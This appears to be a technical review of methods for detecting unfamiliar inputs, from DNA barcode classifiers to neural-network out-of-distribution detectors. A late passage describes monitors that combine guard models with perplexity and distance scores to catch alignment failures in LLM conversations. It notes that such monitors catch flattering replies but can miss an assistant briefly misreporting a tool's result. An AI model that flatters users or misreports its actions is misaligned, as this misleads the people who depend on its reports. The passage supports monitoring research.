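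His alternative, cross-validation by identity, controls how similar the test sequences are to the library. For a target of 95%, he splits a library so that each test sequence is about 95% identical to its nearest match in the training set, and discards any sequence that would break this rule. He repeats this at 100%, 99%, 97% and 90% and averages the results. At 90%, most test sequences belong to genera missing from the training set, while at 95% some do and some don't. A biologist can measure how similar a real sample is to the library without knowing what the sample contains, and then look up the error rates for that similarity.

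The test design changes which program looks best. Edgar ran both leave-one-out and his own test on a short region of the 16S gene, using a library with at most ten sequences per genus. He compared a nearest-match program with his reimplementation of the RDP classifier at an 80% cutoff.

| Genus accuracy | Leave-one-out | Cross-validation by identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest match, always gives a name | 75.8% | 44.3% |
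| RDP method, 80% cutoff | 70.1% | 46.8% |

Leave-one-out tests include few sequences from genera missing from the library, so they favour the program that always gives a name. Edgar's figures imply that only about 12% of the test sequences came from such genera. He estimated that the same library lacked the genera of 80% of the OTUs from a human gut and 89% of those from soil.

The over-classification rate moved the other way. The RDP method falsely named 25.2% of missing genera under leave-one-out and 15.3% under Edgar's cross-validation by identity. This is probably because leave-one-out removes a single sequence and keeps all its close relatives from other genera, while Edgar's design also removes everything above the target similarity. Leave-one-out therefore contains few unknowns, but they tend to be hard to classify correctly.

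### Low error rates and withheld names

A program can avoid false names by naming almost nothing. In Edgar's tests, the KNN method gave false names for only 0.1% of the genera missing from the library, but it also named only 1.7% of the genera that were in it. Confidence scores also aren't comparable between programs, so an 80% cutoff can be strict in one and lenient in another.

Murali and colleagues therefore adjusted the cutoffs until each program named the same share of the sequences it could have named, then compared their error rates. This changed how SINTAX compared with the RDP classifier. SINTAX's original description reported far fewer errors than RDP made, but most of that advantage came from naming fewer known sequences at the same cutoff. IDTAXA had the lowest over-classification rate on all three of their libraries.

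They also tested the programs on a mock community, a laboratory mixture of known organisms. It contained 20 bacterial genera, all in the library, and yielded 14,072 sequences. They ran each program on these sequences at its recommended or usual cutoff, once with the full library and once with all 20 genera deleted from it.

| Program | Sequences given a genus, full library | Sequences given a genus, 20 genera deleted |
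| --- | --- | --- |
| IDTAXA | 94.2% | 0.01% |
| RDP classifier | 93.3% | 3.8% |
| SINTAX | 94.2% | 8.8% |
| QIIME 2 | 95.4% | 13.5% |
| BLAST, 95% similarity | 97.9% | 17.3% |
| MAPSeq | 96.5% | 24.6% |
| SPINGO | 96.5% | 26.7% |

For IDTAXA, 0.01% is one or two sequences. Even those may not be errors, because IDTAXA also reported two unexpected genera with the full library, and Murali and colleagues suspect contamination. The other programs reported between 9 and 65 genera that were not in the mixture.

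Although IDTAXA assigns names more conservatively, it named about as many sequences here as the other classifiers when the genera were present. It named fewer in field samples, giving a genus to only 5.3% of sequences from sediment, compared with 17.7% for the RDP classifier. Murali and colleagues think most of the genera that only the RDP classifier reported were false, but the true contents of the sediment are unknown.

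Deleting an entire genus also makes the test easier in one respect, because the closest remaining relative of each deleted sequence is in a different genus. A missing species can be much harder to notice when its sister species is in the library. Kakabra, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Taxonova*. Taxonova is a neural network that assigns bacterial sequences a confidence at each rank and stops at the lowest rank that meets its cutoff. The team removed 200 species from the library, along with some larger groups, and retrained Taxonova and seven other programs on what was left. Each program then classified sequences from the removed species and 2,000 sequences from species that remained. In a second experiment, the team removed 2,000 species.

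The table gives the share of sequences from missing species that still received a species name. The cutoffs are set so that each program leaves half of the *known* sequences without a species name.

| Region sequenced | Approximate length | Taxonova, 200 removed | IDTAXA, 200 removed | Taxonova, 2,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4 | 250 letters | 4.3% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| V3–V4 | 450 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
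| V5–V7 | 395 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Whole 16S gene | 1,500 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Full ribosomal operon | 4,900 | 2.2% | 20.7% | 4.2% |

IDTAXA over-classified less on all four 16S regions, but Taxonova did much better on the operon, a longer stretch that includes the 16S gene and its neighbours. Taxonova's rates rose when more species were missing. The cause is uncertain because removing 2,000 species (1,817 at V4, where no more qualified) also shrank the library by 17–33%. Taxonova had to leave 65% of the known sequences unnamed to bring every rate in the last column below 5%. Kraken 2 could get below 5% in every region only by naming nothing.

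These low rates can still produce many false names. If half of a sample of 1,000 sequences comes from species missing from the library, then at the 8.7% rate the program names about 250 of the 500 known sequences and gives false names to about 44 of the others. Roughly 15% of the sequences it names therefore come from missing species. If 900 of the 1,000 come from missing species, it names about 50 known sequences and 78 unknown ones, so most of its species names are false.

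Real rates of false naming may also be higher for poorly represented groups. Kakabra and colleagues removed a species only if at least four other sequences from its genus would remain. *pr2‐Wormifier*, which describes a tool for building marine protist libraries, argues that the RDP classifier is less likely to give false names in well-represented groups, where several relatives can split its votes. If Taxonova behaves similarly, the test left out the species most likely to be misnamed.

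Taxonova's results also show the limits of testing a classifier only on species in its library. On mock communities whose species were all in the library, it had the lowest rate of false species reports among the eight programs in 38 of 39 test sets. Kakabra and colleagues caution that this result applies only to communities the library covers, and recommend a higher cutoff for environmental samples. They also ran Taxonova on Edgar's benchmark. At its usual cutoffs, Taxonova had the highest species accuracy on one 16S dataset but left 55.7% of the known sequences unnamed, compared with 5.8% for the RDP classifier.

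Short insect barcodes show a similar trade-off. Richardson, Bengtsson-Palme and colleagues (2018), in *A reference cytochrome c oxidase subunit I database curated for hierarchical classification*, tested a program called Metaxa2 on a 157-letter stretch of COI. It gave a species name to 5.4% of sequences whose species was missing from the library, but it named a species for only 56% of all the test sequences. It gave a genus name to 8.9% of sequences whose genus was missing. Earlier tests of the RDP classifier had found rates between 21.3% and 67.8% for missing genera, though with other markers and libraries.

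### Recognising a new species and placing it

BayesANT includes "new" among its possible answers, so testing can also show whether it puts a new species in the right part of the taxonomic tree. Zito and colleagues trained it on 80% of a set of 34,624 barcodes from 10,985 species of Finnish arthropods and tested it on the rest.

In their first scenario, they chose the test sequences at random, and 884 (about 13%) belonged to a species or larger group with no training data. In the second, they repeatedly picked a family at random and then one sequence from it, so small families came up as often as large ones. With 476 families and about 6,900 picks, all the sequences in a very small family would probably end up in the test set, leaving none for training. The number of test sequences from groups with no training data rose to 2,672 (about 39%).

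| | Random test set | Families equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cases recognised as new | 77.9% | 93.8% |
| New cases also placed correctly | 31.1% | 33.7% |
| Known species named correctly | 93.1% | 93.7% |

BayesANT therefore gave a known species' name to 22% of the new cases in the first scenario and 6% in the second. The second rate is probably lower because that scenario's unknowns, though more numerous, were easier to detect. An insect from a family missing from the library resembles the listed species less than an insect whose sister species is listed.

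A sequence counted as correctly placed only if the program assigned it to the exact branch where the new group begins. For example, if the training data lack the fly genus *Acidia*, the correct label for *Acidia cognata* is a new genus in the tribe Trypetini. The label "a new species of *Trypeta*", a known genus in that tribe, would correctly mark the fly as new but put it in the wrong genus. BayesANT placed only about a third of new cases correctly, so its "new" label is more reliable than the position that comes with it.

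BayesANT also wrongly labelled some sequences from known species as new. It called 958 sequences new in the first scenario and 2,736 in the second. Subtracting the correct detections leaves about 270 and 230 false alarms, or roughly 5% of the sequences from known species in each scenario.

Zito and colleagues tested the effect of letting the model answer "new" by removing that option. Without it, accuracy on known species rose to 95.5% in the first scenario and 96.7% in the second, but the model got every new case wrong. Across the whole test, allowing "new" raised species accuracy from 83.3% to 85.2% in the first scenario and from 59.4% to 70.6% in the second. The option helps more when more of the sample is new. These figures come from a library compiled with unusual care, with test and training sequences from the same country, so accuracy may be lower in less-studied places.

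### Unknown species with a known species' barcode

Some unknown species are impossible to detect from the barcode because their sequence is identical to that of a known species. Fujisawa and Imai measured how common this is in 34,408 insect sequences from 20 genera. They treated species with at least 15 sequences as known and the rarer ones as unknown, which gave them 5,986 unknown specimens. They compared their neural network with two nearest-match methods, one using genetic distance and the other BLAST similarity. All three used cutoffs designed to accept about 95% of known specimens.

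The table shows the percentage of unknown specimens that each method accepted as a known species. The last column shows the percentage of these specimens whose sequence was identical to one from a known species.

| Fragment | Errors added | Neural network | Genetic distance | BLAST | Identical to a known species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 650 letters | none | 12.8% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
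| 300 | none | 12.6% | 14.0% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| 150 | none | 15.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| 650 | 2% | 17.1% | 14.7% | 14.2% | – |
| 300 | 2% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 19.8% | – |
| 150 | 2% | 24.2% | 27.2% | 27.0% | – |

When an unknown species has a sequence identical to one in the library, the distance between them is zero, so no distance cutoff can reject the match. At 150 letters, BLAST missed 17.0% of the unknowns, and 16.1% were undetectable because they had an identical match. A better distance method could therefore improve on BLAST by at most 0.9 percentage points at that length, and by up to four points at 650 letters.

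The neural network missed slightly fewer unknowns than this floor at 150 letters. Some known specimens fall outside the cutoff, and because the network gives identical sequences identical scores, it also flags any unknown specimens with the same DNA. A detector can get below the floor only by rejecting known specimens in this way.

This also helps explain how Taxonova reached 4.3% on V4, where the problem is worse. In Edgar's balanced library, two identical V4 sequences have a 37% chance of belonging to different species. At 4.3%, Taxonova was leaving half the known sequences unnamed, and those can include sequences that several species share.

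*BarcodeMAE+* tests its models on fungi from species that aren't in the training data, after discarding any test sequence that exactly matches a training sequence. This keeps a model from scoring well through memorisation, but the results don't show how the models handle an unknown species that shares its barcode with a known one.

A larger library can raise the floor on missed unknowns. Sampling a known species more thoroughly adds more of its variants to the library, and some of them are shared with its unlisted relatives. When Fujisawa and Imai halved the number of specimens per species, the share of unknowns with an identical match fell from 16.1% to 13.2% at 150 letters, and the distance methods missed slightly fewer unknowns. Adding the missing species would still help, because the program could then at least report that two species share the sequence.

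Fujisawa and Imai use these results to estimate how many specimens a survey might misidentify. About 17% of the specimens in their dataset were unknown, and the floor for short fragments is about 16%. Multiplying the two gives 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.027, so up to about 3% of all specimens may get the wrong species name.

That estimate depends heavily on the 17%, which comes from well-studied genera, mainly in North America and Europe. Only 82 of the 13,078 genera examined had enough data to qualify. If 60% of specimens were unknown and the miss rate stayed the same, nearly 10% of all specimens would get a false name. The miss rate might be lower in a poorly studied fauna, where fewer unknown species have a close relative in the library. But with sequencing errors in 2% of letters, the methods missed 24–27% of unknowns at 150 letters, which raises the estimate to between 4% and 5% even if only 17%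 are unknown.

Fujisawa and Imai recommend using the longest fragment possible. They also suggest sequencing additional genes or using other information, such as where the insect was caught or what it looks like, which could separate species with identical barcodes.

### Different letters matter for identifying and for detecting

BLAST still named 94.6% of known specimens correctly with 150 DNA letters, compared with 97.3% with 650. Adding errors lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points across the methods but raised the share of missed unknowns by 6.4 points.

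Detection may suffer more partly because the two tasks can depend on different parts of the barcode. Suppose every known species in a genus has an A at position 200. That position doesn't help tell them apart, so training a network to name them doesn't teach it to use that position. But if an unlisted species has a G there, the G is strong evidence that it is not one of the known species.

Fujisawa and Imai looked for this difference by estimating how strongly each part of the barcode affected the network's output. For naming known species, the influential parts were mostly those that vary a lot within the genus, with correlations between influence and variability of 0.41 to 0.76. For detecting unknowns, the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.45. They tested one kind of network, and other methods may use different letters, but the result suggests that a short barcode chosen because it separates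 the known species well could leave out the letters that would reveal an unknown one.

Still, the network tended to miss fewer unknowns in the genera where it named known species more accurately. The correlation was moderate (−0.48), with accuracy on known species accounting for less than a quarter of the variation in missed unknowns.

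## How does a neural network signal that an input is unfamiliar?

A neural network computes many numbers before it outputs a label, and some of them tend to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. OOD detectors turn some of those numbers into a score. The choice of numbers matters because two inputs can produce identical values in one part of the network and very different values in another.

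### Open-set recognition and the softmax baseline

Scheirer and colleagues formalised open-set recognition in 2013 as the task of giving each input a known label or rejecting it. According to Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Scheirer and colleagues also defined "open space risk", the risk of labelling data far from the known training examples. The definition did not specify how to measure "far", or whether to measure it between raw images or between the numbers a network computes from them. According to *MetaMax* (2022), Scheirer and colleagues' own system extended the support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

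A developer can add an "other" class for familiar things that nobody needs to identify. Bendale and Boult call these "known unknowns" and point out that nobody can collect examples of everything else.

For neural networks, the standard starting point is to score each input by its largest softmax probability, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The detector flags an input if this probability is below a cutoff. They knew that the probability is a poor measure of confidence. A network they trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But the method only needs unfamiliar inputs to score lower than familiar ones on the whole, and the unfamiliar inputs usually did in their tests on images, text and speech.

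In one of those tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel held out 12 of 52 news subjects from the training data. A random article from a held-out subject had a lower top probability than a random article from a remaining subject about 95% of the time. This figure is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the scores separate the two groups completely. When they held out 5 of 20 internet newsgroups instead, the AUROC was 75%.

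### Same probabilities, different logits

The class scores that a network feeds into softmax are its logits. Consider two inputs to a network with three classes.

| | Logits | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8.003 |
| Input B | 2, −4, −5 | 0.997 | 2.003 |

B's logits are A's logits minus six, so softmax gives the same probabilities, and no cutoff on those probabilities can separate A from B.

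The last column is $\log(e^{8} + e^{2} + e^{1})$ for A, and the same formula with B's logits for B. This value is always slightly above the largest logit, so it reflects how strongly the input matched any of the classes, which softmax discards. A cutoff of 5 would accept A and flag B.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this quantity with its sign reversed and call it the energy:

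$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is a constant, usually 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy. The paper gives a real pair of images much like A and B. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a similar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

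A cutoff on the energy is equivalent to a cutoff on the probability of an extra option with a fixed logit. If the three-class network had a fourth option whose logit was always 5, softmax would give that option a probability of about 5% for A and 95% for B. The "unknown" branch in PROTAX, the DNA classifier, is closely related to this extra option.

The energy score relies on familiar inputs producing higher logits, but the usual training objective does not require this. It rewards a high probability for the correct class, and lowering every logit by six doesn't change any of the probabilities. Training still tends to produce the pattern. Liu and colleagues show that it raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, and for a familiar input the correct logit usually dominates the log-sum-exp. An unfamiliar input can still get a high logit if it has the features the network uses to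 recognise a known class.

Some methods use all the softmax probabilities instead of just the largest. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fit an isolation forest to the probabilities a network gives for ordinary validation images. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random, and a point that ends up alone after few splits counts as unusual. The method needs no unfamiliar images and no change to the network, but it can't tell A from B either, because their probabilities are identical.

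### Distance from the training data

Just before the logits, a network represents the input as a longer list of numbers called features. The insect networks of Fujisawa and Imai have 128 of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of each known class. They average the features of each class's training examples to get a centre $\mu_c$, and calculate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around the centres. The score for an input with features $z$ is

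$M(x) = \max_c \, -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An input that differs from the nearest centre by 2 on the first feature alone has a squared distance of (2/2)², or 1. The same difference on the second feature alone gives (2/0.5)², or 16.

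The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier's features can also have other distributions, so using softmax doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. As further support, they found that assigning each image to its nearest centre was about as accurate as using softmax. This shows that the centres are in useful places, but it is weaker evidence about the edges of the clouds, where a detector has to draw its cutoff.

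Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features statistically and found that the classes were not Gaussian. Their own method makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every list of features to length 1, stores the lists for all training examples, and measures the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$

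The detector flags the input if $r_k$ is too large. It uses the same nearest-match search as DNA identification, but compares learned features instead of letters. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes. With $k = 1$, one odd or mislabelled training image could make everything near it look familiar, but with $k = 50$ it would take 50 such images.

Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance did not work well on the raw features of a standard classifier, so rescaling them was essential. Contrastive training, which pulls examples of the same class closer together, improved the results further. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the nearest-neighbour method as its main outlier detector.

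Both distance methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a network can be trained to tell trucks from cars without learning what distinguishes a dog from either. The same problem arises with the DNA letter that all the known species in a genus share.

### OpenMax adds an "unknown" class

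Bendale and Boult's OpenMax replaces a neural network's final softmax step with one that also estimates the probability that an input is unknown. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), it was the first deep open-set classifier that could be trained without background examples of other classes.

The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly. For each class, OpenMax averages their logits and measures how far each image's logits lie from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values, and here it describes how far from the average a real member of the class can be. For a new input at distance $d$, the estimated probability of being an outlier for that class is

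$w = 1 - e^{-((d-\tau)/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. OpenMax lowers the logits of the highest-scoring classes (ten of 1,000 in their experiments) in proportion to $w$, with the largest reduction for the top class. It adds up everything it has removed, makes that total the logit of a new "unknown" class, and applies softmax to the longer list.

Suppose the average logits for the top class are 8, 2 and 1, the same as A's, and the class's training images all lie within a distance of 3 from that average. For simplicity, assume OpenMax adjusts only the top class. A lies at the average, so its logits don't change, and "unknown" gets a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.03%. B is 10.4 away, so $w$ is close to 1 and nearly all of its top logit of 2 moves to "unknown". Softmax over 2, 0, −4 and −5 then gives "unknown" a probability of about 88%.

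OpenMax can't reject an unfamiliar input whose logits resemble those of a known class. For example, Bendale and Boult note that a different kind of shark or large fish may produce nearly the same logits as a shark from a known class. They therefore also reject any input whose top probability is low. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that OpenMax handled distant unknowns well but lost its advantage when the unknowns resembled the known classes.

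Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk. The proof uses distance between logits, so it does not cover an unfamiliar image that the network maps close to a known class. *MetaMax* keeps the Weibull step but fits it to the scores that images receive for classes they do not belong to, so it does not need to store an average for every class.

### How probable is the input itself?

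A density model learns how probable each possible input is, without learning any labels. A detector can then flag inputs with a low probability. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_D$, the usual approach is to predict each element from the ones before it and add up the logarithms:

$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$

This score should not share the classifier's blind spots, because the model has to predict every part of the input, including parts that don't help tell the classes apart. But the model can give unfamiliar inputs higher probabilities than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models did this with pictures of house numbers.

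One explanation is that the most probable inputs are not always typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but a real sequence will have about 600. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares a new input's probability with the range the model gives for familiar data. This test can flag an input as unfamiliar because its probability is too high.

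In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a density model on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The probability the model assigned to a fragment depended heavily on the fragment's share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacterial genomes. The model could therefore assign a high probability to a fragment from a new class because of its overall composition, even if the fragment contained no pattern characteristic of the known classes.

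To correct for this, Ren and colleagues train a second, "background" model on the same sequences after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10–20%. This destroys most of the specific patterns but leaves much of the overall composition. The score is the difference between the two models:

$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$

If a fragment is probable only because of its composition, both models give it a high probability and its score is near zero. BayesANT similarly compares a known species with a generic member of the same genus. Correcting with the background model raised the AUROC on the new bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755, but many new fragments still looked familiar. The correction also depends on the background model capturing the misleading property without the useful ones, which may be hard to arrange when nobody knows the misleading property in advance.

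### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. All of them have to fit the training data, so they should mostly agree on familiar inputs, but training doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks each give 98% probability to a different one of three classes, the average for each class is about 33%, so the combined prediction is very uncertain even though each network is confident.

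*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) tested this by showing letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The average prediction became more uncertain as the ensemble grew. The networks' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts, and comparing their predictions can't reveal an error they all make. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and for each prediction by the number of networks.

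### Training with sample outliers

The methods so far use only familiar data. Outlier exposure adds a large collection of other examples to the training, in the hope that the network will learn a general habit of giving unfamiliar inputs uncertain predictions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[H(U; p(x'))]$

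The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier $x'$, and with three classes that minimum is log 3, or 1.10. If B were one of the sample outliers, its logits would produce a penalty of 4.34, so training would push them closer together. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

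The outliers don't need to resemble the unknown inputs the network will later receive. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers of small images with photographs scraped from the web as outliers, and text classifiers with sentences from Wikipedia. A network that reads house numbers, trained with those photographs, also became better at flagging emojis and street-sign letters. The outliers did need to be varied, though. When they were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers.

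Liu and colleagues combine this idea with energy. They train the network to keep the energy of known inputs below one limit and that of the sample outliers above another, instead of evening out the probabilities. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* describes a simpler alternative, which puts all the outliers into one additional class. Both methods rely on the outliers the developer collected, so the network may still miss an unknown that looks much more like the known classes than those outliers did.

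### Setting the cutoff without seeing unknowns

All of these methods can set their cutoff using known data alone, as Fujisawa and Imai did for insects. This determines the false positive rate but doesn't measure recall, which depends on unknowns that nobody has seen yet.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* uses a version of this procedure for nearest-neighbour distance. It calculates the distance for each of $n$ reference examples, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the cutoff, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cutoff is the 9,500th distance. If the network was also trained on those examples, new inputs from the same classes may lie slightly farther away, and the real false positive rate may be above 5%.

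Papers on these methods often report FPR95, which can mislead readers because many papers count *known* inputs as the positives. In work by Liu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, FPR95 is the share of unknowns that pass when the cutoff accepts 95% of known inputs, so an FPR95 of 30% means a recall of 70% for unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues count unknowns as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknowns.

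Most methods also need extra data or have other settings to choose.

| Method | Data needed besides the trained classifier | Settings besides the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | None | None |
| Energy | None | $T$, usually left at 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Training examples with labels | Which layers to use |
| Nearest neighbour | Stored features of the training examples | $k$ |
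| OpenMax | Correctly classified training examples | Number of distances to fit, number of classes to adjust |
| Density model | Known examples, labels not needed | For the likelihood ratio, how many letters to change |
| Ensemble | The original training data, to train more networks | Number of networks |
| Outlier exposure | A large, varied set of outliers | $\lambda$ |

Researchers have often used some unknowns to choose the settings in the last column. Bendale and Boult recommend trying combinations on a mixture of training images and a sample of images from other classes. Ren and colleagues chose how many letters to change using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, none of which belonged to the classes in the final test. They also show that simulated unknowns can serve the same purpose. In an experiment, it is fair to tune on unknowns that are separate from those in the final test,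 but a developer who has no unknowns, or only ones very different from those the classifier will meet, may choose worse settings.

### From one label to a long text

A guard model is a classifier with two classes, so the same methods apply to whole conversations with small changes. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adapts several of them. Its version of Mahalanobis distance fits a single Gaussian cloud to the guard model's last-hidden-layer activations on safe training conversations, whereas Lee and colleagues fit one cloud per class. A conversation far from that cloud is unlike the safe examples, whether or not the guard model classifies it as harmful.

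Their ensemble uses the highest "unsafe" score from its five guard models, so one high score is enough to flag a conversation. They also prompted a language model to state how certain it was about a conversation's safety. They set each method's cutoff so that the method flags 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

Feng and colleagues do not use the detectors to replace the guard model. They add the two scores together:

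$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda \, S_{\text{OOD}}$

The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits were much smaller. $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce recall for *known* kinds of unsafe conversation, so choosing it requires no examples of new kinds.

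A language model can also act as a density model. It writes or reads text in small units called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each step is therefore a classification, with the next token as the label. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted a text of $T$ tokens:

$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$

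Feng and colleagues fine-tune a language model to predict complete safe conversations, including the user's messages, and treat high perplexity as a sign that a new conversation is unfamiliar. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

Because perplexity is an average, a short unusual passage can have little effect on the perplexity of a long text. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens, of which 980 have a probability of 0.5 and 20 have a probability of 0.001, its perplexity is 2.26. An unremarkable conversation in which every token has a probability of 0.4 has a higher perplexity, 2.5. Feng and colleagues saw this effect in their data. Perplexity worked well on flattering replies, where many tokens were unusual, but was less useful when an assistant misreported the result of a software tool and only a few tokens revealed the error.

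A text can also have high perplexity without being unfamiliar, because a model may assign similar probabilities to several continuations of a familiar sentence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) studied systems that withhold an output when its quality is likely to be poor. Perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality when the inputs resembled the training data. When they did not, combining perplexity with a separate out-of-distribution score worked much better than using perplexity alone.

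It is harder to apply the distance methods at every token, because the developer of a detector usually can't examine a large language model's training data, and the vocabulary may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two newer scores to these conditions. One measures how closely the features at a step line up with the weights that the last layer uses for the model's preferred token. The other measures how far the features would have to move before a different token came out on top. For the preferred token $\hat{c}$ and an alternative $c$, that distance is approximately

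$D(z, c) = \dfrac{|f_{\hat{c}}(z) - f_c(z)|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$

where $f$ is a token's logit and $w$ its weights in the last layer. Both scores need the average features of the training data. Liu and colleagues replace that average with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, which they can calculate from the last layer's weights. They also ignore most of the vocabulary when measuring distances, because the distances to irrelevant tokens are always large and add noise. On a set of commonsense questions, the best results came from comparing the preferred token with the 1,000 closest alternatives.

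The final score is again an average over all the steps, so it may miss a brief anomaly, as perplexity does. Liu and colleagues designed and tested these scores to catch wrong answers, and they may be poor at detecting new kinds of text even if they do that well. A model can be uncertain when answering a familiar kind of question, and it can write confidently about something it has never seen.

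## How well do these detectors work, and what limits them?

Detectors flag most inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they miss many that resemble a known category. On the hardest recent image test, the best system catches fewer than half of the unknowns. Faulty test sets explain some of the measured errors, but others persist even in very large networks. For some combinations of known and unknown data, no algorithm can avoid such errors.

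The miss rates below are the shares of unknowns that pass when the cutoff accepts 95% of known inputs.

### Unknowns that resemble known categories

OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests, divides unknowns into "near" and "far". *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) describes near-OOD images as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD images as substantially different.

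The gap between the two can be very wide. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and NINCO is a set of hand-checked images that belong to none of them. Textures contains images of surface patterns, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

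| Known images | Near unknowns | Missed | Far unknowns | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | MNIST | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | MNIST | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 60.9% | Textures | 18.2% |

On ImageNet, the gap is partly a result of how the test sets are grouped. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that OpenOOD groups them by how hard they are to detect, because ImageNet's classes are so varied that similarity in meaning is a poor way to divide unfamiliar images.

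In some applications, unknown inputs resemble known ones even more closely. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" tests, in which known and unknown images overlap as much as possible, such as the same face with a different expression.

Unknowns that differ more from the known data can be harder to detect. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 22 existing detectors with a new one of their own. In some settings, several detectors that rely on logits did worse on the most extreme unknowns. With ImageNet as the known data, the energy score had an average AUROC of 41.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This means it tended to rate unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

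### Known classes hidden in the test sets

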